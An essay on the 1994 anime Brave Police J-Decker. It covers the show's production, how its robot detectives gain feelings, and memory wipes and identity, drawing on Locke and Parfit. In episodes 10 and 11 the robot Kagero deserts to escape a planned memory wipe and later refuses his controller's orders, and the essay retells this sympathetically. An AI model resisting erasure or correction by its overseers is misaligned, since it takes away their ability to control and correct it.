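# Brave Police J-Decker: a police robot's "Super AI" and how it gains a heart

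## The series, its makers and its premise

*Brave Police J-Decker* is a Japanese animated television series for children about a squad of robot police detectives and the ten-year-old boy who commands them. The studio Sunrise made it, and Nagoya TV and TV Asahi broadcast its 48 episodes between 5 February 1994 and 28 January 1995. The robots run on "Super AI", an artificial mind on a chip that lets them think, feel and act for themselves. The first of them, Deckerd, gains what the show calls a *kokoro*, which English descriptions usually translate as "heart". The Japanese word covers both heart and mind, and the series uses it for a robot's feelings, self-awareness and conscience together.

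To someone who has never seen anime (Japanese animation), the show may look odd on the surface. Most episodes are crime stories in which the culprit, often a scientist, has a giant machine or creature, such as the flying robot with magnetic beams in the first episode or the panda enlarged by growth serum in the eighteenth. The robots investigate, and when the opponent is too big for them, they fold into vehicles and lock together into something bigger. Deckerd turns into a police car, and he combines with a huge truck, the J-Roader, to form J-Decker, the robot of the title. The Brave Series Wiki's fan encyclopedia entry *J-Decker* gives a character's explanation of the name, in which J stands for the Japanese police and "Decker" is an altered spelling of *deka*, an old word for detective. Between fights the robots go to the office, where each has his own gigantic desk, a detail that the Ogiue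 Maniax blog post *The Past of Giant Robot Pilots, Today* singles out.

### The premise and the cast

The story is set in the fictional Nanamagari City in the early 21st century, which was the near future in 1994. Criminals have begun using robots, and biological monsters appear in the streets. The Metropolitan Police respond with the Brave Police, a unit of robot detectives. Sunrise's catalogue entry, *BRAVE POLICE J-DECKER*, describes their Super AI brains as "capable of independent thought". The police order this ability, but they do not ask for a robot that can grow fond of anybody.

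Deckerd gains his heart by accident. Yuta Tomonaga, a fourth-grade boy, stumbles on him while the police are still building him and keeps returning in secret. *The Brave Police J-Decker*, the official character page for the later game Super Robot Wars 30, credits this secret friendship with giving birth to a heart "within his metallic chest". Brave Series Wiki's *Brave Police J-Decker* gives the fullest outline of what follows. The police wipe Deckerd's memory before he enters service, despite Yuta's protests. A criminal in a large robot then attacks the parade carrying Deckerd, intending to steal him. Deckerd, dormant in a truck, hears Yuta's voice, wakes and wins the fight. The police hire Yuta as "boss" of the new unit.

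Three adults in the police become important later. Juzo Saejima, the superintendent general, conceives the Brave Police and appoints Yuta. Ogiue Maniax notes his weakness for grand poses and cool-looking robots. Shunsuke Todo, the engineer who designs the robots, is clearly attached to them. Kazuto Azuma is Saejima's strait-laced deputy.

The unit grows quickly. The Build Team (McCrane, Power Joe and Dumpson, who turn into construction vehicles) starts out without Super AI and receives it after the police see how differently Deckerd performs. Drill Boy, who acts the youngest, joins them later, and Gunmax transfers from the traffic patrol. Shadow-Maru is a ninja robot who does much of the detective work. Kagero is his prototype and, in the show's terms, his brother. Regina Argine, a twelve-year-old with a Cambridge doctorate, heads Scotland Yard's version of the project. She comes from Britain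 with Duke, a robot ambulance she built to be a "perfect" officer whom no emotion could sway. Sunrise's synopsis counts seven robots, excluding Duke.

The villains include Eva Fahrzeug, who invented an intelligent computer and was put in frozen imprisonment for experimenting on human beings to make a better one. Her son Neuva infiltrates a company named Excellent under the false name Tony Crusader and kills the scientist Victim O'Rand there. An android with an evil version of Victim's personality takes the scientist's place and builds the Chieftains, enemy robots that also run on Super AI. Since the heroic and enemy robots have the same kind of mind, whatever the show considers good about Deckerd cannot come from the chip alone.

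### A toy programme, and three kinds of robot

*J-Decker* is the fifth of the eight Brave series, which Sunrise produced with the toy company Takara, one a year from 1990 to 1997. With one exception, their stories are not directly connected. The collaboration grew out of Transformers, the line of robots that turn into vehicles. Takara's American partner Hasbro had grouped several of Takara's toys under that name, and the rights had become complicated. Around the end of a Japanese Transformers series, a Takara executive asked Sunrise for something similar with a different approach. Takara generally worked out how each toy transformed, and the designer Kunio Okawara decided how it looked.

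The intended viewers were three to five years old. The initial slogan was "animation that does not appear in anime magazines", and the makers of the first series, *Brave Exkaiser*, set out to avoid complicated themes. Many people at Sunrise disliked the plan. The studio had made its name with *Mobile Suit Gundam* and other war stories for older viewers, and the producer Takayuki Yoshii had to spend much time persuading its executives that small children needed a way into robot shows.

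The structure of *J-Decker* reflects the toy business, with new robots and combinations introduced throughout the series. The Build Team's combined form is complete in episode 8, Shadow-Maru gets a two-part story in episodes 10 and 11, a sixth member joins in episode 14 and a motorcycle detective joins in episode 19. Deckerd and Duke combine into a larger robot in episode 29, and Shadow-Maru becomes a cannon in episode 43. Shadow-Maru's toy is a remoulded and recoloured version of the Transformers figure Sixshot. This schedule also gave the writers occasion to think about minds, because each new robot toy was a new person in the story who needed a temperament, a reason for joining and a relationship with the boy.

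The robot heroes of the eight series come in three kinds. Some are living beings from elsewhere that inhabit vehicles, as in *Exkaiser*. Others are Super AI robots, machines that people built and gave a humanlike intelligence. In the remaining series, a human hero merges with a robot.

The difference matters because it determines where the robot's mind comes from. An alien who moves into a car had a mind before anybody on Earth met him. When a human merges with a robot, we can assume the result has feelings because the human already had them. A built robot has a mind only because somebody decided to give him one, and they could have decided not to, as the police at first did with the Build Team. Somebody also owns his chip, which an engineer can open and a thief can steal. His makers choose his purpose too, and Deckerd had no say in joining the police.

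Sunrise could have written its robots simply as brave machines that talk. The series before *J-Decker*, *The Brave Express Might Gaine* (1993), already had robots with Super AI. Brave Series Wiki treats *J-Decker* as the show that took the earlier series' idea of the robot as a human-built AI and concentrated on it. The episode titles partly support this. The third is *Kokoro aru Nakama-tachi*, roughly "comrades with hearts", the thirty-ninth is "Soul of the Machine", and the forty-seventh, just before the finale, is "Heart to Heart".

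### The director and the writers

Shinji Takamatsu directed *J-Decker*. He had worked at Sunrise since 1983, and the first series he directed was *Might Gaine*. In 2015 he gave two short interviews to fan blogs at Otakon, an American anime convention, which contain his clearest remarks in English on what he was trying to do.

In *Otakon 2015*, Reverse Thieves suggested to Takamatsu that *J-Decker* was the series truest to the spirit of the franchise. He called the question tricky. He said the Brave shows began as a way to sell toys to preschool children and gradually shifted towards anime fans, until the last, *The King of Braves GaoGaiGar*, was wholly for adults. His favourite was the first, *Exkaiser*, and he described *J-Decker* as "my personal response of how I would do the Brave series".

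In Ogiue Maniax's *Otakon 2015 Interview*, Takamatsu recalled being told that *Might Gaine* would have good toys and bad toys, and that they would battle. He said the staff felt they had to put up some resistance, then added that by the staff he meant himself. He objected to the idea that a fight between two products was enough of a story, but insisted that he loves toys and had grown up on shows that existed to sell them.

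Takamatsu doesn't mention Super AI or hearts in either interview, and his remark about resistance concerns *Might Gaine*. The interviews suggest only that, as director of *J-Decker*, he wanted to return to where the series had begun, and that he had already refused to let a toy show be only a toy show. He kept the friendship between a boy and a robot but replaced the visitor from space with a machine from a police workshop. His reasons for that change can only be inferred from the episodes.

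The head writer, Hiroyuki Kawasaki, wrote or co-wrote 20 of the 48 scripts, including the first three, the last five and episode 25, in which Deckerd dies in the line of duty. Shō Aikawa wrote eight, including the two-part story that introduces Shadow-Maru. Takamatsu drew the storyboards (shot-by-shot plans) for five episodes, including the first and last.

### The sale of the studio

In 1994, while *J-Decker* was on the air, Bandai bought Sunrise, Takara's partner on the Brave series. Bandai was the toy company behind the *Gundam* merchandise and competed directly with Takara, which was paying for the Brave series.

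The producer Masuo Ueda described the sale in a series of posts in 2022, which Gundam Unofficial's *Staff Social Media* has in English translation. Ueda learned of it in 1993 at a café in Ginza, where three of Sunrise's executives told him that they were getting old and that Bandai understood the company best. Only a handful of people knew. By Ueda's account, the producer responsible for Takara, presumably the same Yoshii who had argued for the Brave series, found out, went red in the face and told the president to take it back.

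Yoshii had reason to be alarmed. Ueda explains that Bandai had sponsored Sunrise's programmes in the Nagoya TV time slot from 1982 until January 1988, when it turned down the studio's next proposal. Sunrise needed to keep the slot, so it took a hurried plan to Takara, and the Brave series grew out of that connection. Ueda had heard rumours that people at Bandai were frustrated by this, and six years later Bandai owned the studio.

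Loveridge (2022), in *Anime Director Shinji Takamatsu Discusses Sunrise Shuffling*, reported a series of posts in which Takamatsu dated Sunrise's decline to 1994, when the old management "suddenly sold their shares to Bandai and left". He wrote that Sunrise had until then been a cosy company, like a small local business that had released a hit by accident. Ueda had been just as surprised by the sale but, looking back, supposed that joining Bandai had been a success.

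Takara's immediate response was to suspend the following year's Brave show. In a November 2021 interview for the studio's own site, Sunrise World, Takamatsu recalled that he had therefore approached *J-Decker* as the end of the Brave series, which suited his wish to return to its roots. It is less clear how early he began to think this. If only a few people knew of the sale in 1993, it is unlikely to have suggested the premise, which had to be ready for a first broadcast in February 1994. It more likely influenced the later episodes, and the title of the finale, "Goodbye Boss", reads as a farewell. Before the run ended, Takara proposed another series, *The Brave of Gold Goldran*, and the Brave shows continued for three more years.

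### A second life in games

*J-Decker* reached a new audience through *Super Robot Wars 30* (2021), part of a long-running series of strategy games that brings robots from many anime into one story. *J-Decker* was new to the main series, and the game labels it a "New Entry". Kagero and Victim appear as secret characters.

*J-Decker* was included in *Super Robot Wars* partly because of the games' producer, Takanobu Terada. In *Super Robot Wars Producer Takanobu Terada on Classic Robots and Power Rangers*, Sutton asked him in 2023 how his team chose between old shows and recent ones. Terada answered that younger colleagues now made many of the choices and that his own taste ran to the robots of the 1970s. But he "pushed heavily" for *J-Decker* because he had gathered feedback from South-East Asia and found that people there liked the show. He gave no figures and did not explain what they liked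 about it.

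## How friendship gives a robot a heart

### Months in a basement

Yuta meets Deckerd by falling down a vent in what looks like an abandoned warehouse and landing in the laboratory where Deckerd is still half finished. Yuta then visits him in secret for months.

TV Tropes, a site where fans catalogue storytelling devices, gives the most detailed description of how those months change Deckerd. By this account, he begins with a complex, adaptive AI built to understand people and work alongside them at a basic level. He can follow speech and help with an investigation. Yuta treats him as a person, and the AI learns so much from this that Deckerd gradually becomes an intelligent individual who can feel. He can neither recognise nor understand his feelings until a final push from Yuta makes him self-aware.

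Brave Series Wiki gives the last steps in the opposite order. Yuta visits several times and teaches Deckerd about life, and the AI becomes self-aware before its heart begins to develop. The difference may just be loose wording, since *kokoro* covers both self-awareness and heart. The official page for Super Robot Wars 30 doesn't explain how the heart develops, but all three sources agree on the cause.

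According to TV Tropes, the designers had not thought it possible for a robot to develop feelings. Tropedia, another fan site, has the same claim, but its article is largely the same text, so it is not independent confirmation. The police's behaviour is consistent with the claim. Once Deckerd turned out to be self-aware and friends with a schoolboy, Saejima had to change the rules to make the boy an inspector, as Brave Series Wiki recounts, and Saejima's deputy, Azuma, became the programme's strongest critic.

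The designers had unintentionally made humanlike feelings more likely. Deckerd was going to work among the public, so it made sense to give him a human shape and a face people would accept. The TV Tropes contributors think this body, together with his grasp of speech and Yuta's company, explains why his emotions turned out so much like ours.

It is less clear what friendship does that other training would not. TV Tropes gives two answers on the same page. Its opening summary says Yuta grants Deckerd "a soul and sentience just by being his friend", which makes friendship close to magic. Further down, it treats friendship as a source of information for a machine that learns. If the second answer is right, anyone patient enough could have supplied the information. Todo's engineers were working on the robot during the same months, and Todo loves his machines. But the engineers were there to build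 a police officer, while Yuta came to see a friend, and only his visits get the credit. The story has no second robot that an engineer talked to as much without befriending it, so we can't tell whether affection mattered or just the amount of conversation.

The heart also causes an engineering problem. In episode 2, Deckerd first tries to combine with his truck, the J-Roader, and has trouble because becoming self-aware has changed his code. Brave Series Wiki credits Yuta with helping him through it, in time to beat a magician who is attacking Japan with an air force. The trouble returns in episode 29, when the nature of his Super AI has corrupted the data he needs for combining with Duke. The writers evidently thought of a heart as a real change to the machine, one that causes problems its owners had not planned for.

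### Gaizonite and the Build Team

Episode 3 comes closest to an experiment. Gaizonite, an alien with a silicate body, arrives on Earth in a meteor and takes over machines with red lightning from its antennae. The eyes of the robots it controls turn red. It can seize all three robots of the Build Team, which still has no Super AI because the force is arguing about it, but it cannot seize Deckerd, who has one. The Build Team gets its upgrade because of this difference. The episode's title, "comrades with hearts", strongly suggests that Deckerd's heart is what protects him.

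This is weaker evidence for the power of friendship than it looks. Deckerd differs from the other three both in having Super AI and in having spent months with Yuta. TV Tropes attributes his immunity to both his Super AI and his sentience, but nothing in the episode separates the effect of his Super AI from that of his friendship. That would require a robot with Super AI and no friends. As the same page observes, Gaizonite's power at this stage isn't really mind control either. It works on electrical systems, including simple AIs. On that reading, Deckerd resists because he has a will of his own, wherever it came from.

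The police reason like engineers and install the part they can. This works remarkably well. McCrane turns out calm and dislikes violence, although he is an excellent shot. Power Joe has a quick temper and a passion for kung fu, and he quarrels with his teammates. Dumpson fights like a wrestler. The three robots have the same job and received their minds at about the same time, yet they are already quite different people. We would have no reason to expect these differences if a chip were only a more powerful calculator.

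### When a heart is no protection

Gaizonite returns in episode 26 and this time captures Deckerd, whom two of the Chieftains have just nearly destroyed. Victim, the android who built the Chieftains, has put Gaizonite's mind on a Super AI chip, which lets it reach a mind like Deckerd's. Gaizonite merges Deckerd with his larger body into Satan J-Decker, who rampages and attacks his own friends in episodes 26 and 27.

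TV Tropes treats Deckerd's sentience as an obstacle that the new chip removes. This is only just consistent with episode 3, because lightning can control machinery but only a mind can control another mind. But it means that the quality that protected Deckerd in February had made him vulnerable by July. He may also simply have been too badly damaged to resist anybody. He was healthy at the first capture attempt and nearly dead at the second, so the comparison is no more conclusive than the one in episode 3.

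In the truck in episode 1, he heard Yuta's voice and broke free. This time, according to TV Tropes, he is released when Gaizonite flees, and his body returns to its injured state. His colleagues have to fight him first and then recover what is left.

In the finale, Big Mother, the flying fortress of Eva Fahrzeug and her son Neuva, broadcasts a signal through the mouth of its figurehead (episodes 45 to 47). Their plan is called the Hameln Project, after the German town whose children followed the Pied Piper. According to TV Tropes, the signal affects Super AIs in general, while another fan description limits it to machines that carry a chip named after the Fahrzeugs. If both are right, the police have been building their detectives around a component that goes back to Eva's own research and that she knows how to command, regardless of any friendships the robots form.

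King, Bishop, Pawn and Rook, the four working robots of Scotland Yard's Brave Police, all have Super AI. According to Brave Series Wiki, the signal in episode 46 makes them turn on and destroy one another while Regina and Duke look on in horror. The show never explains whether they survive, and TV Tropes criticizes it for having Regina enjoy a picnic later without mentioning them. Early materials for a second season had them repaired, but Sunrise never made that season.

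Their destruction makes Yuta decide to go into the last battle with Deckerd. The police have fitted J-Decker with manual controls in case Deckerd's AI goes offline, and these let the boy keep fighting. This is a striking change for a series about robots who need no pilot. In episode 3 the machine's own mind was the defence against outside control, but by the end the defence is a human pilot, who has no chip for the signal to reach. Neither TV Tropes nor Brave Series Wiki explains how the other robots get free. The title of episode 47, "Heart to Heart", suggests that the writers wanted the bond between Yuta and Deckerd to be central to the ending, but the only safeguard the fan accounts describe is the manual controls.

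### Duke, the officer who was not supposed to feel

Regina Argine would have seen a warning in Deckerd's case from the start. Her father, a policeman, refused to arrest her mother for a crime she had committed. Regina concluded that his feelings had made him fail in his duty, and that emotions, including friendship and love, were evil. Duke was her remedy, and she meant him to replace Deckerd.

Regina's argument deserves more respect than a children's show usually gives it. In episode 1, Deckerd smashes his way out of an armoured truck because his friend Yuta is in danger. His loyalty happens to help the police because the person threatening Yuta is a criminal. Regina could fairly ask what Deckerd would do if Yuta had broken the law.

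Duke is stiff and formal, with a knight's sense of honour. He speaks little and calls Regina "Lady". But he does have feelings. He tries to be the perfect policeman because he hopes to see her smile again, and an officer without feelings would not care whether she smiled. As he spends time with the other robots, he also comes to doubt what she taught him and decides that even anger and hatred are not always evil. Regina's design therefore fails at the first step, because she taught Duke to think poorly of emotions but did not prevent him from having them.

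Regina believes she has failed with Duke, and at one point tries to make Deckerd "perfect" instead. Deckerd's friendship with Yuta weakens her certainty, and the Satan J-Decker crisis, which peaks in episode 27, "Perfect Tears", ends it. When the possessed Deckerd is about to attack her, Duke calls her Regina, the only time he uses her name, and finds the strength to combine with his fire engine and save her. After almost losing him, she begins to show her own feelings. Episode 41, "Regina's Recollections", returns to her past and has her present the British robots who will destroy each other five episodes later.

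The rescue is a good counterexample to the claim that emotion always makes an officer worse, but it doesn't address what happened in Regina's family. Duke never has to choose between duty and affection, as her father did, because both give him reason to protect her.

### Whether the next heart needs a friend

Friendship explains how Deckerd got his heart, but it is much less clear that it explains how the other robots got theirs. Their Super AI originates from his, and according to TV Tropes, every robot with this Super AI gains a humanlike mind. Tropedia's version describes them all as copies of Deckerd and notes that this bothers nobody in the story. If so, Yuta had to spend his months in the basement only once, and the police could then manufacture hearts, starting with the Build Team's upgrade in episode 3.

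Gunmax, the motorcycle detective who arrives in episode 19, is independent, mixes English into his speech and refuses to work with Yuta at all. He plainly has a personality before he feels any affection for his future boss, so Yuta did not give him his mind. Gunmax joins the team after Yuta nearly sacrifices himself to save him, which gives him a reason to trust somebody.

The other robots form similar bonds. McCrane grows close to Seia Onoue, an officer in the defence forces, especially after he rescues her brother. Power Joe makes friends with Yuta's classmates. These friendships come after the chip and shape what each robot cares about. Deckerd, who knew Yuta before there was a Brave Police for the boy to command, is the only one who calls him "Yuta", while his colleagues say "Boss".

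Most plausibly, the chip gives a robot the capacity for a heart, and the company it keeps shapes what that heart becomes attached to. The show isn't consistent about this, because makers can also program a robot's character in advance. Regina gave Duke his rigid devotion to duty, and TV Tropes describes the enemy Chieftains as evil only because somebody programmed them to be, and as decent if flawed people underneath. Their AI comes from Kagero, the prototype whom the villains robbed, so some of that decency could be inherited. But if a programmer can make a robot with a good heart act wickedly, a programmer could presumably also make one with a bad heart act well, and it becomes hard to say what Yuta's kindness added that an engineer could not have programmed.

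Victim is the best evidence that such programming isn't always permanent. Neuva made him an unwitting servant, but he turns good late in the series, after his makers have rebuilt him as a giant robot. The Chieftains are harder to defend, and TV Tropes lists no scene that shows their better side. In episode 29, two of them, rebuilt and stronger, merge into a single armoured robot, and one kills the other to control the body. Deckerd and Duke also combine for the first time in that episode, and both survive despite the great risk.

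## Erased memories, copied minds and a robot's death

### The wipe before the parade

Brave Series Wiki gives no reason why the police decide to erase Deckerd's memory, including his months with Yuta, before he enters service. They may have seen the wipe as the last step in commissioning a machine, the way an office clears a computer before giving it to a new employee.

According to the wiki, Deckerd reactivates when he hears Yuta's voice during the attack on the parade. TV Tropes adds that he regains his memories in time to punch through the armoured truck and rescue his friend. Without his memories, Deckerd might have answered a voice he no longer knew, but in the TV Tropes version he knows that Yuta is shouting.

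If the memories came back, the wipe can't have destroyed them. A shout couldn't have restored several months of conversation by itself, so it must have cued memories still stored in the robot. Either the police erased less than they thought, or the writers wanted friendship to work a miracle and didn't consider where the memories had been stored.

TV Tropes points out that a reporter on a Detroit crime story in the same episode is named Alex Murphy, like the hero of *RoboCop* (1987). In the film, criminals kill Murphy, a Detroit policeman, on duty, and a company rebuilds him as a machine with his memory erased. The small joke suggests that the writers knew they were telling a similar kind of story. Murphy's past comes back to him in fragments and he never returns to his family, while Deckerd regains his past within the episode, in front of his friend.

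### Kagero's chip and Kagero's body

The police seem to learn little from this. In episodes 10 and 11 they hunt Kagero, the prototype they built to test Shadow-Maru's system of multiple transformations. Kagero can turn into a police car or a dragon, and the two robots trained together. According to Brave Series Wiki, he goes rogue when he finds out that his memories will be wiped once testing is complete. In another fan account, the police plan to delete his AI altogether.

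To an engineer these are different operations, because a wiped chip could still run a new robot. Kagero might not have cared about the difference. If the wiki is right, he deserts to avoid what the police had already done to Deckerd, and he has no reason to expect a boy's voice to bring him back.

Shadow-Maru first tells the Brave Police to stay out of the case, then lets his brother Kagero go in return for a promise to cause no more trouble. Ken Shinjo, an engineer who had helped to create and train both robots, then catches Kagero. Shinjo was born with a disease that gives him violent coughing fits and severe pain, and he has long dreamed of an android body. According to Brave Series Wiki, he removes Kagero's chip, intending to copy his own personality into it and use it in a submarine. Shinjo had always complained that personalities served no purpose in police robots.

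Without its chip, Kagero's body keeps fighting as a mindless war machine. According to the wiki's page on Kagero, the body had also been reprogrammed as a distraction, while the page on Shadow-Maru gives the chip's removal as the only cause. Shadow-Maru has to destroy the body to save the others. He then tracks the chip to the submarine and walks into a trap. As the damaged submarine starts to sink, Kagero, who is now its AI, refuses Shinjo's orders and says he no longer wants to fight. He lets Shadow-Maru and Shinjo escape and goes down with the submarine. His last wish was for his brother to join the Brave Police or, according to the Shadow-Maru page, to live a good life, and Shadow-Maru does join.

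The police wanted to erase Kagero because they had finished testing him. Companies that retire AI models face a milder form of the same decision. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but not to act on those preferences. Preservation would have spared Kagero deletion, but he couldn't have trained with his brother while his chip was in storage.

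### Killed in action

Episode 24 is a comedy. According to TV Tropes, the preview that follows it shows only past moments between Yuta and Deckerd, and then the title of the next episode, "Deckerd, Killed in Action". The Japanese title uses *junshoku*, the word for a death in the line of duty.

Despite the title, Deckerd may not really die. TV Tropes says the first two Chieftains beat him "near death", while another fan account says they killed him. Gaizonite then takes over his body, and Duke leads the unit in his absence. His colleagues get him back and put his Super AI into a new body. He wakes in episode 28 with no memory of them.

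The fan accounts differ on why he lost his memories. TV Tropes attributes the loss to trauma, from both the physical damage and being forced to attack his friends. The other account mentions the loss together with the new body and gives no cause, which makes it sound like a failed transfer. A change of body is a poor explanation by itself, because the robots routinely move between bodies. They use spare ones, some human-sized and some toy-sized, while engineers repair the originals, and TV Tropes mentions no memory loss from these moves. Trauma also makes the recovery easier to understand, because a person with amnesia may still have the memories but be unable to reach them, whereas data lost in a transfer would have to be restored from another copy.

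Deckerd recovers his memories, and Duke becomes his second-in-command. One week later, in episode 29, Deckerd has to risk his memories again. He and Duke can combine into Fire J-Decker, but doing so is highly likely to erase one robot's memory completely. TV Tropes puts the chance of both keeping their memories at 0.002 per cent. They combine, and both remember everything.

### The scientist who forgot his murder

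Shinjo never got his own personality onto a chip, but the Excellent company copied someone else's. According to TV Tropes, Neuva Fahrzeug shot the scientist Victim O'Rand, then put a copy of the dead man's brain on a Super AI chip and installed it in an android disguised as a human. He made the android forget the shooting and programmed it to do his bidding unwittingly. It is fair to infer that Victim takes himself for the original, since he can't remember being shot, but TV Tropes doesn't quite say so.

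It is not entirely clear whose mind is on the chip. According to the wiki's page on Kagero, Excellent copied Kagero's captured AI and used it to build both Victim and the Chieftains. The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is to suppose that Kagero's AI provided the working machinery and O'Rand's brain provided the personality, much as Shinjo had planned for himself. If so, some of Kagero may have ended up in the villain.

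Victim later visits Shinjo in a Tokyo detention centre and tries to recruit him. Shinjo, who has by now concluded that he was a cowardly narcissist, refuses and is badly beaten. Victim apparently doesn't know it, but he has what Shinjo used to want, a human mind in a body that doesn't get ill. Regina also visits Shinjo, to ask how she could remove all evil from a Super AI. He refuses to help and asks her whether it is possible "to purge evil from man and make him all good".

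Neuva had tried the reverse with O'Rand, but it didn't last. Victim's late change of heart doesn't bring back O'Rand, whom Neuva killed.

### Who counts as the same person

Side by side, the four cases look like this:

| Case | Body | Chip | Memories | Character | Who recognises him | Same person to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deckerd, episode 1 | Same | Same | Erased, then back | Same once he wakes | Yuta | Yes |
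| Kagero, episodes 10 and 11 | Destroyed after the chip is out | Survives until the submarine sinks | Apparently intact | Intact | Shadow-Maru | The chip yes, the empty body no |
| Deckerd, episodes 25 to 28 | New | Same | Lost, then back | Unclear during the amnesia | Yuta and the team | Yes |
| Victim O'Rand | Human body dead, android in its place | New, with a copy of his brain | Copied, except for the murder | Made evil, later good | No friend of the dead man in the fan accounts | Unclear |

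The body matters least. Shadow-Maru can destroy a body that looks exactly like his brother Kagero because he knows Kagero is no longer in it, and he then follows a chip to the bottom of a submarine.

The philosopher John Locke would have agreed with him so far. In the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), Locke argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and that it reaches back as far as he can remember past thoughts and actions as his own. He imagined a prince's soul, with all its memories, entering the body of a cobbler. The neighbours would see the cobbler, but he would be the same person as the prince. Kagero in the submarine is a very similar case.

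Deckerd's amnesia is harder for Locke to explain. A robot who remembers nothing of Yuta would seem not to be the person who befriended him, yet his colleagues treat him as Deckerd from the moment he wakes. Locke's own example of forgetting concerns memories that can never be retrieved, which leaves some room for Deckerd to count as the same person, since his memories turn out to be retrievable. But his friends can't know that in advance, so they must be judging by something other than memory.

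Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a looser version of the theory. Parfit counted many direct psychological connections besides memory, including intentions that a person later carries out, lasting beliefs and desires, and character traits. Connectedness is strong if at least half the usual number of these links hold from one day to the next, and overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity. If Deckerd woke with his temperament, his language and his sense of duty, many of the links would have survived. The fan accounts don't describe what he was like during the amnesia, so the episode itself would be the best evidence.

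The series treats copies differently from Parfit. He thought that if a process produced two people who were each continuous with him, neither could be him, because one person can't be two. But he also thought this hardly mattered, since the psychological connections are what we have reason to care about. On that view, Excellent's copies of Kagero's AI could be good news for Shadow-Maru, provided they kept his brother's memories and character. Neither TV Tropes nor the wiki describes him looking for his brother in a Chieftain. To Shadow-Maru, Kagero was on one particular chip, which is at the bottom of the sea.

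Treating the chip as a brain fits the robots best. A robot goes wherever his chip goes and can lose his memories and still be there to recover them, but a copy of him is somebody else. The writers probably never set this out as a theory, and fans don't apply it consistently. TV Tropes says that Neuva made Victim forget "he had shot him", as if the android were the man who had been shot, while another fan account describes an android built with an evil version of O'Rand's personality, which makes them sound like two people.

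Other episodes also deal with copying. According to Tropedia, the theme of episode 36 is distress about being a clone. In episode 37, a marine biologist builds a giant cyborg whale using the thought patterns of his dead son.

### Memories that come back

The writers can be criticized for threatening Deckerd's memory three times in 29 episodes without ever doing him lasting harm. The wipe comes undone when Yuta calls, the amnesia clears up within an episode, and the combination with Duke succeeds despite odds of one in 50,000. A child could reasonably conclude that nobody can erase a person whom somebody loves enough. The police also did something terrible to Deckerd in the first episode, but nobody has to answer for it because it didn't work.

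The loss lasted longer for the first audience than it does in a summary. Episode 25 aired on 23 July 1994 and episode 28 on 13 August, so children spent three weeks with a Deckerd who was dead, possessed or a stranger. TV Tropes singles out episode 25 as the one that breaks Yuta.

Kagero is the better answer to the complaint, though he answers only half of it. Nobody rescues him on screen, although his brother loves him and reaches him in time to talk. The police lose him because they planned to erase him, which is as close as the series comes to making them face a consequence for the practice. He drowns with his mind apparently intact, so his death shows that the writers were willing to let a robot die for good. But they never had Deckerd live on with his memories of Yuta permanently gone, which is the loss the complaint is about.

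Sexton's (2025) study of other robot stories, *Programmed Pain*, helps explain the difference between Deckerd and Kagero. Sexton argues that violence against robots in fiction often destroys an identity so that the story can create a new one, and that the robot frequently emerges with more agency or a stronger claim on our empathy. Her main examples include Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, whose android hunter, Rick Deckard, has nearly the same name as the police robot. Deckerd fits the pattern loosely, but he comes back as the friend he was before. Kagero's destruction changes his brother, a loner who joins the team because of it.

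Kagero's death may not be final outside the television series. TV Tropes reports that an official manga, rare and never sold outside Japan, reveals that he was alive and gives him his own story. In the *Brave Saga* games, he joins the team if players keep the submarine's guards from killing him.

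## Whether the robots count as persons, and how viewers read the show

The police force that planned to erase Kagero also gives its robots desks, a leader and a second-in-command, and the robots have friends outside work. According to TV Tropes' *Funny / Brave Police J-Decker*, in episode 4 Power Joe meets Yuta on the way to school and scoops him up in his excavator bucket to get him there on time. He then transforms to impress the other children, and later disrupts Yuta's social studies class by tapping on the windows. In another episode, criminals shoot Deckerd several times when he goes after them alone. He can't get up, and something like blood runs from his mouth, so a child watching would see an injured man.

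Even so, according to TV Tropes, both allies and criminals dismiss the robots as "only machines". Some people accept that the robots can feel but still deny them equal worth with humans, or the freedom to choose for themselves. Azuma, Saejima's deputy, does this in one episode, which the site doesn't number. The robots are unhappy about it, but they keep protecting people. In the same episode, Shadow-Maru explains to Yuta that although robots are sentient, their purpose is to protect humans, even if it means losing their own lives.

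Azuma denies both that robots have equal worth and that they should be free to choose, but these are separate claims. The first is about moral status, or whether a being's interests count for their own sake, and the second is about who runs that being's life. Yuta's interests count as much as any adult's, but a ten-year-old can't normally decide where he lives or whether he goes to school. Someone could therefore agree that Deckerd's life matters as much as Azuma's and still want the police to decide where Deckerd works. They would need a further argument, perhaps that robots are too easy for others to control. Azuma could make that argument quite well by the end of the series, after Satan J-Decker and the Hameln signal, but it would justify precautions without showing that a robot's life is worth less.

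This is surprising coming from Shadow-Maru, because losing Kagero made him want to die too, and he has more reason than anyone to ask whose lives the police are willing to sacrifice. He may have thought about it and believe in the work, which he took up because Kagero wanted him to, or his makers may have built that belief into him.

### Who decides the robots' future

The titles of three late episodes suggest a decision about what the robots are and what will happen to them. Episode 39, "Soul of the Machine", uses *tamashii*, the ordinary word for a soul, where the title of episode 3 used *kokoro*. But the criminal in episode 39 is a car dealer who builds a robot to steal cars, and the fan accounts don't link the episode to any decision about the Brave Police.

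Episode 40, "Brave Police Disbanded!", turns out to be a dream, "twice" according to TV Tropes. At least part of the dream is Deckerd's. The unit isn't really disbanded, so the robots' position doesn't change, but the episode shows that the writers thought a robot detective might dream about losing his colleagues.

The Japanese title of the finale, "Goodbye Boss", uses the characters for Yuta's name but gives their reading as "boss". Deckerd is the only robot who calls the boy "Yuta", so the title combines his name for the boy with the one the other robots use. TV Tropes doesn't describe the farewell or identify who brings it about, and the title fits several endings, including the robots leaving or the boy leaving. The abandoned plans for a second season suggest that Sunrise expected to use at least some of the characters again, but they don't show who would have ultimately decided the robots'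 future.

Earlier in the series, humans make the large decisions, such as whether the Build Team should have minds and who commands the unit. The fan accounts never mention a robot having a vote on any of these. Saejima, the robots' most enthusiastic supporter, also has three robot butlers, whose names come from robots in earlier Brave series. They are there as a joke for fans, and TV Tropes doesn't say whether they have Super AI. If they do, keeping them as servants would seem inconsistent with his support for the police robots.

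### What fans and reviewers see in the robots

Scholars do not appear to have studied *J-Decker*, though they have used *Mazinger Z*, an older robot series, to discuss religion and technology, and *Digimon Adventure* to discuss legal personhood. The published readings of *J-Decker* in English come from fans, and there is little evidence of how Japanese, Korean or Chinese viewers understood it.

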